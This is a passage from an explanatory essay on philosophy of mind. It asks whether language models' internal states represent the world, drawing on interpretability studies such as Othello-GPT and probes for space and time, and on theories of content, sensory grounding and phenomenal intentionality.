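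Causal links could settle what the map represents, since a surveyor drew it by looking at the valley. Putnam replied that "causes" is one more word that a permutation could reinterpret. His critics answered that the causal links themselves connect the map to the valley, whatever anyone means by "causes". If they are right, the permutation argument doesn't defeat causal theories of content, but it does show that structure alone doesn't determine content.

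### Using the match

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams accepts that structural correspondences are easy to find. He argues that a correspondence can give a state content only if the system *exploits* it.

The system's processing has to respond to the relation among its internal states. Williams takes an example from Nicholas Shea in which neurons differ slightly in colour. Someone could pair Marta's neurons with her neighbours, matching darker neurons to taller people, but nothing in her brain reacts to a neuron's colour. The match between internal states and the world also has to help explain the system's success. Relations among states in a frog's brain might happen to match the distances between asteroids in a distant galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

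Marta's map meets both requirements when she uses it to drive to the mill. She heads north because the mill's dot is above the bridge's, and she arrives because the dots match the valley. She would get lost if the mill were somewhere else, but her journey would be the same if one of the three sisters grew taller than another.

Success is harder to define for a language model. Suppose Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone heard about it. A model that still answered "Warsaw" would have failed if its task was to name the capital, but succeeded if its task was to predict what people write. Williams thinks the model's training determines its task. This makes the theory depend on history again, so it again faces the puzzle of the untrained model with matching weights. On his account, that model would have no task and so could not succeed at one.

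Williams also describes a way to test whether a model exploits a match between its internal states and the world. A model's states for countries and cities might match the real pattern of capitals, or they might match the pattern of which names occur together in text. The patterns differ because people often mention Australia with Sydney and Nigeria with Lagos, which aren't capitals. Researchers could change the activations to fit one pattern more closely, then the other, and see which change improves the model's performance more. If fitting the real capitals does, the model is exploiting a match with the world.

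The evidence so far is less direct. Jack Merullo and colleagues found that some models answer such questions by adding a particular vector to an activation. When they added the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" to an activation for China, the model produced "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases. Williams takes the result as a sign that a model's processing can respond to relations between vectors, but the result doesn't show whether these relations match geography or text.

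### A board inside a model

Some of the clearest evidence comes from a small model that learned to play Othello, a two-player game on a board of 64 squares. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained the model, which was based on GPT-2, on lists of moves. Each disc a player places must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so the list of moves doesn't directly show who holds a square.

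The model, Othello-GPT, was never given a board or the rules, but its moves were nearly always legal. This was true even in games that began with the one opening move, out of four possible, that the researchers had left out of its training. Li's team then trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes did badly, but more complex ones were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

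A complex probe might itself have reconstructed the board from traces of the moves, so the researchers also edited the model's activations as if one disc had been the other colour. The model then chose moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one. Li compared this to a crow that listens to people calling out their moves and lays out seeds in the pattern of the board. If someone rearranges the seeds and the crow then calls a move that is legal only in the new arrangement, it must be using the seeds.

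Neel Nanda and colleagues soon worked out why the linear probes had failed. The model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Because the players take turns, "mine" means black on one move and white on the next. To tell whether a disc is black, a probe has to combine whose disc it is with whose turn it is, and no single weighted sum can do that. When Nanda's team used linear probes to look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, the probes were almost always right. When the team erased discs from the model's internal representation of the board, its moves changed as predicted.

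Later work qualified these results. Nanda's team noticed that the model relied less on its inner board near the end of a game, perhaps because shortcuts work when few squares are left. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues argued that the model computes its moves from the board using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general ones. But in 2025 Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard found that larger models learn similar inner boards. These studies support the claim that such models use a representation of the board, but not that they reason about it as a person who knows the rules would.

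The model's internal board may also be laid out like a real one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) plots the directions that Nanda's probes found, and neighbouring squares appear next to each other in rough rows and columns. But Li's team had seen a weaker version of this pattern in random data, and nobody has shown that the model uses the layout.

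Othello-GPT most plausibly represents the state of the game, which is the same whether people play with discs, on a screen or in their heads, rather than a particular board. One version learned from random games generated by a computer, which no one had ever played with discs on a table. Turning every move in a game through 180 degrees also produces another legal game, so the lists of moves fit the board equally well either way up. Structure comes close to fixing the content here because an Othello position is itself little more than a structure. It is less clear that structure would do the same for Marta's bridge, which is a particular thing in a particular place.

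### Real maps and false ones

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of real places and times in Llama 2, a text-only model. They gave it the names of cities, landmarks and events. They took the largest version's layer 50 activation for the last token of each name, and trained linear probes on these activations to predict the latitude and longitude, or the date. When they plotted the predictions for names the probes had not been trained on, the places formed a recognisable map of the world and the events fell roughly in chronological order.

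The researchers trained the probes on real coordinates, so the map alone doesn't show that the model uses it. Yida Chen and colleagues built on an early version of the study and tested this on two smaller models. When they moved the activation for a city away from its real coordinates, the models got much worse at naming the city's country. Moving the activation closer helped only slightly. Williams notes that these models had been trained only to predict text, so how often their answers were true was the wrong measure of success. The team also didn't compare real distances with patterns of words.

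A model can also make good predictions from a bad map. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on directions for taxi rides in New York. Nearly every turn the models proposed was possible. But a model with a coherent map should give the same options after any two routes that end at the same junction, and these models often didn't. When the researchers reconstructed the map implied by a model's directions, it contained impossible streets, some of which passed over others. Even rare detours, at about one in a hundred turns, reduced one model's share of valid routes from nearly all to about two-thirds.

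A model trained on random routes handled detours much better than models trained on efficient ones, probably because its training data included more of the wrong turns a driver can take. This suggests that the training data was partly at fault and that transformers can learn better maps.

Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test on physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a transformer on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict where planets would go next. Newton's law states that the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them:

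F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers further trained the model to predict forces, then looked for the formula that best described its answers. The formula was not Newton's law, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used. This is not very surprising, because someone who knows the shape of an orbit can predict a planet's position without any idea of force. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them.

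Ziming Liu and colleagues developed this comparison in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026). When they changed how the model received and predicted positions, it learned to fit ellipses. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it could no longer fit the whole curve and instead learned to represent forces. So the 2025 result doesn't show that transformers can't learn a physical law. Both studies show that good predictions aren't enough to determine which structure a model has learned, and that researchers have to test it on a task where the possible structures would give different results.

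### Text models and image models

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that if a model trained on text and a model trained on images developed the same internal structure, both might have captured the structure of the world. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this hypothesis, text and images are like different shadows of the same world.

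Huh's team used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, they found the ten others that an image model treated as most similar, and the ten captions that a language model treated as most similar to its caption. They counted how many of the ten matched. Perfect agreement would score 1, and chance about 0.01. Better language models agreed more with the image models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or fewer than two matches in ten. The researchers left open whether this was weak agreement or strong agreement obscured by noise.

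In 2025 Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried to match categories of images to words without any captions, using only the distances between representations within each model. Ten categories can be paired with ten words in 3,628,800 ways. On small sets of categories, their method often did much better than chance. This limits what the permutation argument implies in practice, because two rich and irregular structures may fit together well in only one way. But the researchers had already decided which words should go with which pictures, and Putnam was asking what makes that choice right.

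Two studies from 2026 cast doubt on the convergence itself. Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common measures of similarity between models tend to rise with model size, even when the models have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, the models no longer seemed to converge in their overall structure, though they still tended to agree on which items are close neighbours. Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that agreement fell sharply when they used millions of pictures instead of about a thousand. In a set that large, each picture has very similar neighbours, and the models agreed on broad topics but not on fine distinctions.

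The agreement that remains is evidence that text carries some of the same information as pictures, but it can't by itself show that a language model's state for "horse" refers to horses. A match with an image model's state would help only if that state already referred to horses, and we would then need to explain how it does.

### Beliefs that explain behaviour

On another approach, we can find out what a system believes without looking inside it. Donald Davidson asked in 1973 how someone could use behaviour alone to interpret a speaker of an unknown language. The following year, David Lewis posed a broader version of the problem, in which we are given all the physical facts about a man called Karl and must work out what he believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

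Marta's turn off the main road shows why it is hard to infer beliefs and desires from actions. She may believe the bridge is closed and want to get to town, or believe it is open and want to visit the mill. An interpreter who sees only the turn can't tell which, because a different belief can always explain the same action if the desire changes too. He can learn more by watching where she goes next. Davidson added a *principle of charity*: the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right about the world and mostly consistent.

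*Interpretationists* such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett held that the best interpretation of a system captures all the facts about what it believes. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought the pattern that makes such predictions possible was real, even if the system had no separate internal state for each belief. Machines can easily count as having beliefs on this theory, and its purely behavioural form implies that even Block's machine that looks up its answers has them.

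The theory does not automatically imply that language models have beliefs and desires, however. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) argue that these models have internal representations but may not behave consistently enough to have beliefs and desires. They argue for representations on the grounds that a model's states carry information about the world, affect its output, support reasoning, match structures in the world and result from a process of selection, which they think satisfies several theories of content at once. But a theory of belief also requires the right dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for these inconclusive.

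They cite a study in which models played the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing. An early version of ChatGPT offered more after it had played the one who responds to offers, which might show that it could see the other player's position. Newer evidence comes from coding agents, which break a task into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails. It is natural to explain this by saying that the agent believes a file contains an error and wants to fix it.

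Goldstein and Levinstein give several reasons for caution. The agents they describe get their goals from users and remember nothing between sessions. Small changes in wording can also change what a model does, which they consider perhaps the most serious problem. The first two reasons seem weaker than the third. Employees also pursue goals that others give them, and a man who forgot each day's events overnight could still have beliefs during the day. Some products also now save notes between conversations.

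Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the problem of unstable behaviour. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Alternatively, a single aim, such as pleasing the user, might explain all the differences. The second reply explains little unless it predicts which answers a model will not give, because almost any answer could be an attempt to please someone. Goldstein and Levinstein recommend testing how well a model's strategies in games survive changes to the prompt, which would help show whether it has stable aims.

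### Reading beliefs from the inside

A language model's developers can record its every weight and activation, whereas nobody has all the physical facts about a person. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes using this information about a model to find out what it believes and wants. He calls the long-term goal *thought logging*, a running record of the system's most important attitudes and their contents.

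Most existing methods find concepts. As Chalmers points out, finding that the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active doesn't show whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The Jacobian lens has the same limitation. Even finding the whole proposition wouldn't show what attitude the system takes to it. A system might represent that a war has broken out because it believes this, wants it to happen, or is considering what would follow.

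How a model uses a state might show whether it believes what the state represents or is only supposing it. Suppose a model represents that a bridge is closed. If it believes this, the state should affect the route it recommends and its answers to later questions. If it is only supposing this for a story, the state should affect the story but not the directions it gives to a real driver. Researchers could change the state and check whether the story and the directions change. Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argued in 2024 that studies claiming to find a general marker of truth in models' activations were flawed.

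Chalmers also allows for *generalized* propositional attitudes, which needn't be mental states or have sentence-like contents. A thermostat might represent that the room is at 60 degrees and aim for 70. A mouse's inner map could count too. Researchers can therefore study a model's goals without first deciding whether it has a mind. But because even a thermostat could have attitudes in this sense, a log of such attitudes can't show that the model has beliefs in the sense that Marta does.

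A log also could not replace a theory of content. To enter "believes that horses sleep lying down" in the record, a researcher has to decide that a state is about horses rather than about what raters like to read. An interpretationist would choose the entry that best explains the model's behaviour, while a defender of teleosemantics would look at its training. The two might agree most of the time, but where they differ, we may not be able to settle who is right with more data from inside the model.

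### Mechanisms of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz ask what mechanisms would count as understanding. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects things through facts and tracks changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. *Principled understanding* replaces a collection of facts with a rule that links them.

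Their example of the conceptual level is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When the researchers held the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model wrote that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature affects what the model writes, but an edit so far outside the normal range is weak evidence about how the model ordinarily uses the feature.

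The best example of a model learning a principle is arithmetic on a circle. Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For instance, 55 + 71 is 126, which leaves 13. The model soon memorised its training examples but failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training examples, it suddenly got almost all of the new ones right. Training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over a long list of answers.

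The researchers worked out the method. The model treats each number as an angle, so that 113 steps make a full turn, and adds two angles using rules such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score that depends on

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* is how many times faster than the basic rate the angle turns. The score is highest, at 1, when *c* is the right answer. With only one value of *k*, some wrong answers score nearly as high, so the model combines five. Two are enough to show why this helps with 55 + 71:

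| Possible answer | Score, *k* = 1 | Score, *k* = 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | −0.608 | 0.195 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.994 | 0.790 |

This shows that the model doesn't merely store answers, but it is more doubtful whether it understands addition. Like Dennett's chess program, it follows a rule without having a state that represents the rule, and it can't explain or question what it does. Beckmann and Queloz's evidence is about understanding as the ability to handle new cases by a unified method, and the model has some understanding in that sense. It has none if understanding also requires being able to give reasons.

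The model's method is also fixed once training ends, so Beckmann and Queloz ask separately whether models can discover a new rule while solving a problem. They point to ARC-AGI, a series of tests designed to measure this. A high score would be good evidence that a model can adapt to new problems, but it wouldn't show whether the model uses one compact rule or many partial ones.

Beckmann and Queloz expect to find both understanding and shortcuts in the same model. Large models also combine several methods when they add ordinary numbers, and Othello-GPT seems to use shortcuts late in the game. So a model might understand one problem but answer another that looks just like it with a shortcut that happens to work.

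## Whether content needs the senses or conscious experience

A system that has never seen or felt anything could still have a causal link to horses, a history of training and an internal map. People who doubt that such a system could think may believe that thinking needs *senses*, or that it needs *conscious experience*. These are different claims, though they are easy to confuse because human senses usually produce experiences. A car-park camera that reads number plates takes in light but presumably feels nothing, and philosophers have described minds that have experiences without ever having sensed anything.

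### A thinker without senses

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, argues against the claim about senses. Critics of language models often rely on it, in an argument like this:

1. Language models lack sensory capacities.
2. Genuine thought requires sensory capacities.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

He states the second premise precisely as the claim that, necessarily, anyone who thinks at a given time was able to sense at that time or earlier. This allows a woman who has lost all her senses to go on thinking about what she once saw. The premise also covers every possible thinker, not just humans. Aristotle and Aquinas held that human beings can't think without having sensed, but that angels can.

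"Sensing" could mean receiving input from the outside world, having sensory experiences, or using picture-like representations. Chalmers counts any of these as sensing, and also counts a person's awareness of her own body. This broad definition makes the premise that thought requires sensing easier to defend, but refuting it would also refute versions that define sensing more narrowly.

To refute the claim that thinking requires ever having been able to sense, Chalmers needs only one possible being that thinks but has never had that ability. He calls such a being a *pure thinker*. In the eleventh century, Avicenna described a man created fully formed and floating in the air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they can't touch. Avicenna thought the man would still affirm that he existed. The man is not quite a pure thinker, because he has eyes and limbs that he could use. Chalmers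 instead imagines an AI system with no inputs or outputs, which judges that one plus one is two and then proves that there are infinitely many primes. He argues that we can conceive of such a system, and that what we can conceive of is possible unless something shows otherwise.

Researchers might show that thinking needs senses by discovering that it consists of something that needs them, much as chemists discovered that water is H₂O. Chalmers finds no good candidate for what that something is. Barsalou and Prinz hold that all human concepts are perceptual, but most researchers don't accept this for concepts like *two*, and even Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts of another kind. Putnam's Twin Earth example suggests that thinking about water requires some connection with water, but not that thinking about the number two requires any such connection. The evidence in each case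 suggests that some thoughts depend on perception, the environment or the body, but not that all do.

The weak point in the argument is the step from conceiving of the system to concluding that it is possible. A supporter of a causal theory could say that she has conceived of a machine that goes through the steps of a proof, but not of one that thinks about numbers. The story doesn't explain what makes one of the machine's states stand for the number two. Arithmetic is also the most favourable case for the argument, since numbers, like positions in Othello, may be little more than a structure. The example could therefore refute the claim that *all* thought needs senses without showing much about whether thoughts of horses need them.

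Chalmers accepts that a pure thinker would have a limited range of thoughts. It could think about logic, causes and itself, and even speculate that something outside it causes its thoughts. It could not fully grasp *red* or *dancing*, and it could think of Barack Obama only through a description. But if it received sentences such as "Obama is from Hawaii", it could think about him through other people's use of his name, as Kripke's account allows.

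It would still grasp *red* only partly. Chalmers compares it to Mary, the scientist in a thought experiment Frank Jackson published in 1982. Mary knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what red looks like.

He argues that lacking senses beyond text is no reason to deny that language models can think or refer to things, but he does not argue that they do. He imagines his pure thinkers as conscious, so the example does not directly support the idea that thought is possible without conscious experience.

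### What people born blind know about colour

People born blind show how much language can make up for one missing sense. In a report by the US National Eye Institute (2021), the neuroscientist Marina Bedny describes an idea she traces to John Locke, that a blind person could learn that marigolds are yellow and tomatoes are red but would miss any deeper understanding of colour.

Bedny's team tested this idea in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), which compared 20 people born blind with 20 sighted people. The blind participants were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups judged that two bananas, or two stop signs, are more likely to match in colour than two cars, and they gave similar reasons. They also made similar judgements about invented objects. So the blind participants did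 better on the understanding Locke thought they would lack than on the isolated facts he thought they could learn. Emma Barratt, who reported on the study for the British Psychological Society, thinks their knowledge almost certainly came from language.

Blind people also learn how colours relate to each other. According to *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many know that red is closer to orange than to green. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also tend to feel that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

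Blind people's knowledge of size and colour has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* reports that blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows. In another study, blind people did not use colour to group fruit and vegetables, though most could name the colours.

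None of these tests shows whether a blind person knows what red looks like, so Locke may have been right about that. The participants also had other senses. A woman who has never seen a banana can hold one, smell it and feel it ripen, which gives the word "banana" a connection to the world that a text-only model lacks. The studies therefore show what language can add to the other senses, but only suggest what it could do without them.

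### Sensory features in language models

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared how people and four language models rated about 4,442 English words. The human ratings came from two earlier surveys. In one, 829 people rated words on features such as how pleasant or exciting they are. In the other, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including touch and awareness of the inside of the body, and through movements of five parts of the body. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images.

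They measured how closely each model ranked the words as people did. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings were the same, and 0 means that they were unrelated. An earlier version of the study, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, gives these preprint figures for the two OpenAI models:

| Feature | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven non-sensory features (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
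| Eleven sensory and motor features (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy the thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| How much people experience it by sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| How much they experience it with the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

In the published version, Xu and colleagues also tested whether a model agreed with individual people as well as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons on non-sensory features, they found no evidence that the model did worse. The same was true in only 4 of 24 comparisons on sensory features and 2 of 20 on motor features, and all six of these involved GPT-4. The tests found worse agreement more often on sensory and motor features even though those comparisons used far fewer pairs of people, which makes a difference harder to detect.

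To estimate the effect of images, the researchers measured how closely each feature is associated with sight in people's ratings. The closer the association, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This association accounted for about 70% of the variation across features in GPT-4's improvement, and about 26% in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. Touch was among the features that improved, which might mean visual information helps with other senses.

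But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides images, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to separate their effects. Xu and colleagues also mention that DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as GPT-4, which they cite as further evidence that models struggle with sensory and motor features. DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, however, so its result suggests that better training on text might produce much of the same improvement. Chalmers also reports that versions of GPT-4 with and without images got similar scores on standardized tests such as law exams.

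The ratings also measure something narrower than whether a model has a human-like concept. When the researchers asked models how much they experienced things through the senses, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much human beings experience each thing instead. A person with no sense of smell could correctly answer that people experience roses by smelling them. A high score shows knowledge about human experience, and a low score may only mean that people seldom write about which part of the body they use.

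The models in the main comparison date from 2023, but newer work also found a difference from people. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) used 21 models to repeat two experiments in which people list properties of abstract concepts, and the models' lists differed consistently from people's. It also found signs that Google's Gemma models have internal features for sensory and motor experience, inner states and social life. The properties a model lists may therefore not reflect everything it represents.

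### From pixels to activations

A photograph of a bridge reaches a multimodal model as three numbers for each pixel. In a typical design, software cuts the photograph into squares, perhaps 14 pixels wide and 14 high, so each square contains 14 × 14 × 3 = 588 numbers. A network multiplies these numbers by its learned weights to produce a vector for each square, and adds information about where the square was. Its layers then revise each vector using the others. A final step converts the results into vectors of the size the language model uses.

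The resulting activations carry information about the bridge, and light from the bridge helped to cause them, but that doesn't make them a mental image. The model has the photograph as input, so its situation is closer to seeing than to imagining. Although the input is a picture, the format inside the model may not be picture-like. The vectors might record that the bridge has three arches without preserving its shape, much as a written description would. Nothing in these calculations shows that the model has any sensation.

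Better evidence of imagery would come from a model that received only words. Suppose it read the instructions for combining a D and a J into an umbrella, formed activations like those a drawing of the umbrella produces, and used their spatial relations to find the answer. It would have something picture-like without having received a picture, though it might still have no experience of it.

Chalmers points out that someone could write out the numbers in an image file as text, and that a powerful text-only model might process them just as well as a multimodal model processes the image. If so, it is hard to see why only one of them should have sensory concepts or experiences. Perhaps neither does, perhaps both can, or perhaps only the multimodal model does, because images play a different role in it from text. Chalmers tentatively favours the view that both can. Searle would have concluded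 that neither can, as he did about the robot with a camera.

### Content from experience

According to the *phenomenal intentionality* theory, all original content comes from conscious experience. ("Phenomenal" means relating to what an experience is like.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) describes several versions of the theory.

Terence Horgan and John Tienson argue that perceptual experience has content in itself. When Marta sees a red pen on a table, the red seems to belong to an object at a certain place in the room. In their view, nobody could have exactly that experience without seeming to see a red object there. They also argue that two people whose experiences had been exactly alike all their lives would share many perceptual contents, therefore many beliefs about what they perceive, and therefore many of their other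 beliefs too.

Some defenders support the theory by imagining a brain in a vat that receives from a computer exactly the signals Marta's brain receives. Many people feel that this brain would believe what she believes, including that the bridge is closed, though it has never been near a bridge. A supporter of a causal theory could reply that the brain's thoughts are about something in the computer. The example also doesn't show that content comes from experience rather than internal structure, because the two brains share both. A conceptual role theory could explain the feeling equally well.

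Searle's argument starts from Frege's point that someone can think of one object in two ways, as Marta does when she thinks of the same bridge as the Old Bridge and by its road number. Searle called this a difference in *aspectual shape*, and argued that no unconscious fact about her brain or behaviour could determine it. He concluded that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to produce a conscious one. Under this rule, the *connection principle*, Marta can believe while asleep that the bridge is closed, because she would consciously think so if someone woke her and asked.

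### Whether experience can make content determinate

Other defenders argue that only experience explains how thoughts can have definite contents. They borrow an example from Kripke. Suppose that Marta has only ever added numbers below 57. Her answers fit addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both below 57  
x quus y = 5, otherwise

A person asked for 68 + 57 will probably say 125, which suggests that she meant "plus" all along. But people make mistakes, and her brain can handle only a limited range of sums, so a critic could always find a strange operation other than addition that fits everything she is disposed to say. Similarly, whenever there is a rabbit in front of her, there are also joined rabbit parts, so it is hard to say what physical fact makes her thought about the rabbit rather than the parts. Yet she plainly does mean "plus"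 and "rabbit". Horgan, Tienson and others conclude that her experience settles what she means, because thinking of a rabbit feels different from thinking of its joined parts.

It is unclear how a feeling could settle what Marta means by "plus". What she feels when she thinks the word does not contain all the correct answers to infinitely many sums. Wittgenstein's objection to pictures seems to apply here, since a feeling, like a picture of a cube, could accompany more than one use of a word. A defender can say that the feeling of grasping addition needs no interpretation, but that restates the claim without explaining it.

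The argument also implies that experience involves something beyond the physical facts, because it claims that experience fixes content and that all the physical facts together do not. Anyone who thinks the mind is physical will therefore reject one of the premises. They may hold that some physical fact does distinguish "plus" from "quus", or that our thoughts are less definite than they seem.

### The feel of thinking

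For experience to fix the content of abstract thoughts, thinking must have a feel of its own. The French news sounds different to someone who speaks French than to someone who doesn't. Galen Strawson argued that part of the difference is an experience of understanding, beyond the sounds. Horgan and Tienson point to the sentence "Visiting relatives can be boring", which can be about going to see relatives or about relatives who come to stay. They think readers can feel the difference between the two meanings even when the words in their heads are the same.

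Opponents attribute such differences to images, inner speech or emotion. A reader might picture a long drive for the first meaning and guests on the sofa for the second. To avoid this reply, Angela Mendelovici suggests thinking about a figure with a thousand sides and one with a million. Both look like circles, so the mental images could be the same. If someone also mistakenly called the thousand-sided figure a "megagon", the word for the million-sided one, the inner speech could match too.

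It is hard to tell whether any difference in feeling would remain. Robert Wilson twice tried thinking that George Bush was president. The first time he had images of a Bush speech, and the second time he noticed nothing distinctive. The Würzburg psychologists and Titchener reached a similar deadlock over imageless thought because each side trusted its own introspection. Aphantasia doesn't settle the matter either, since a person without mental images may still have inner speech.

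Mendelovici thinks the experience of thinking is too limited to supply all the content we usually attribute to thoughts. Because she also holds that all content is the content of experience, she accepts that our thoughts, strictly speaking, have less content than we suppose. Her position is consistent, but it weakens the argument from determinacy, which assumes that we think definite thoughts about rabbits and addition.

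### Content without experience

Many explanations in psychology attribute content to unconscious states. In 1991, Melvyn Goodale, David Milner and colleagues described a woman whose brain damage left her unable to report which way a slot was tilted. Yet she turned her hand to the right angle when posting a card through it. The natural explanation is that some state in her brain represented the angle and guided her hand. If she had turned her hand the wrong way, an inaccurate representation of the angle could have explained the error.

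Searle would deny that such a state has content unless it could become conscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a milder response from Horgan, Tienson and Mendelovici, among others. On this view, everyone can agree that the state tracks the angle and guides the hand, and that it is useful to treat it *as if* it represented the angle, and disagree only about whether it really does. This response protects the theory, but it leaves the psychologist with everything she needs. If the state can be accurate or inaccurate in a way that explains success and failure, it seems to lack only conscious experience, and whether content requires that is the point in dispute.

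Unconscious beliefs cause a further problem for Searle. Suppose a manager sincerely judges that women are as capable as men but keeps rejecting better-qualified women. His behaviour suggests that he believes otherwise, though he never consciously judges so. Christopher Peacocke objected on these grounds that a disposition to have the right conscious thoughts is not enough for a belief. Such cases don't refute every version of phenomenal intentionality. Uriah Kriegel holds that an unconscious state has whatever content a perfectly rational interpreter who knew all the relevant facts would attribute to it. On his view, that content derives from the interpreter's own experiences.

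### A model with structure but no experience

Suppose that a language model has a state for spiders, uses it to work out the number of legs, and has no experiences whatever. The theories disagree about its content:

| View | Does the state have content? |
|---|---|
| Mendelovici | No, although treating it as if it did may be useful |
| Searle | No, if the state could not become conscious |
| Horgan and Tienson | No, because the model has no conscious states for it to be related to |
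| Kriegel | Possibly, but derived from an ideal interpreter's experiences |
| Causal, selection-history or structural theories | Possibly, and in its own right, if the model meets their conditions |

The first three verdicts assume that the model has no experiences, which nobody has established. Claude can report what is in its J-space, but this doesn't show that it is or could become conscious of those contents, as Searle requires. On these views, tracing the spider state and swapping it for an ant state can't show whether the model represents spiders until someone has settled whether it has experiences.

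A defender of phenomenal intentionality need not rule out in advance that an unconscious machine could have content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the theory as a claim about the contentful states that actually exist, not about every possible one. Evidence that a model had content without experience would then count against the theory. The argument from determinacy is harder to reconcile with this openness, because it implies that no arrangement of unconscious parts could be enough for content.

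Recent papers on AI divide along similar lines. *No Consciousness?* (Masi 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, argues that there is no meaning without consciousness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi 2026) responds to the assumption behind such arguments by distinguishing the structure of meaning from the conscious experience of it. On this view, a system could understand in the structural sense without the experience. This view fits the evidence from unconscious processing better, but a supporter of Horgan and Tienson would deny that the structure amounts to meaning.

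Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious model might not mean anything by its words. He imagines someone copying hieroglyphs. She is conscious and has a goal, but copying the signs doesn't give them any meaning for her. A defender of phenomenal intentionality can answer that she lacks the particular experience of understanding them. By the same reasoning, a model could feel something while it wrote "horse" and still not be thinking about horses.
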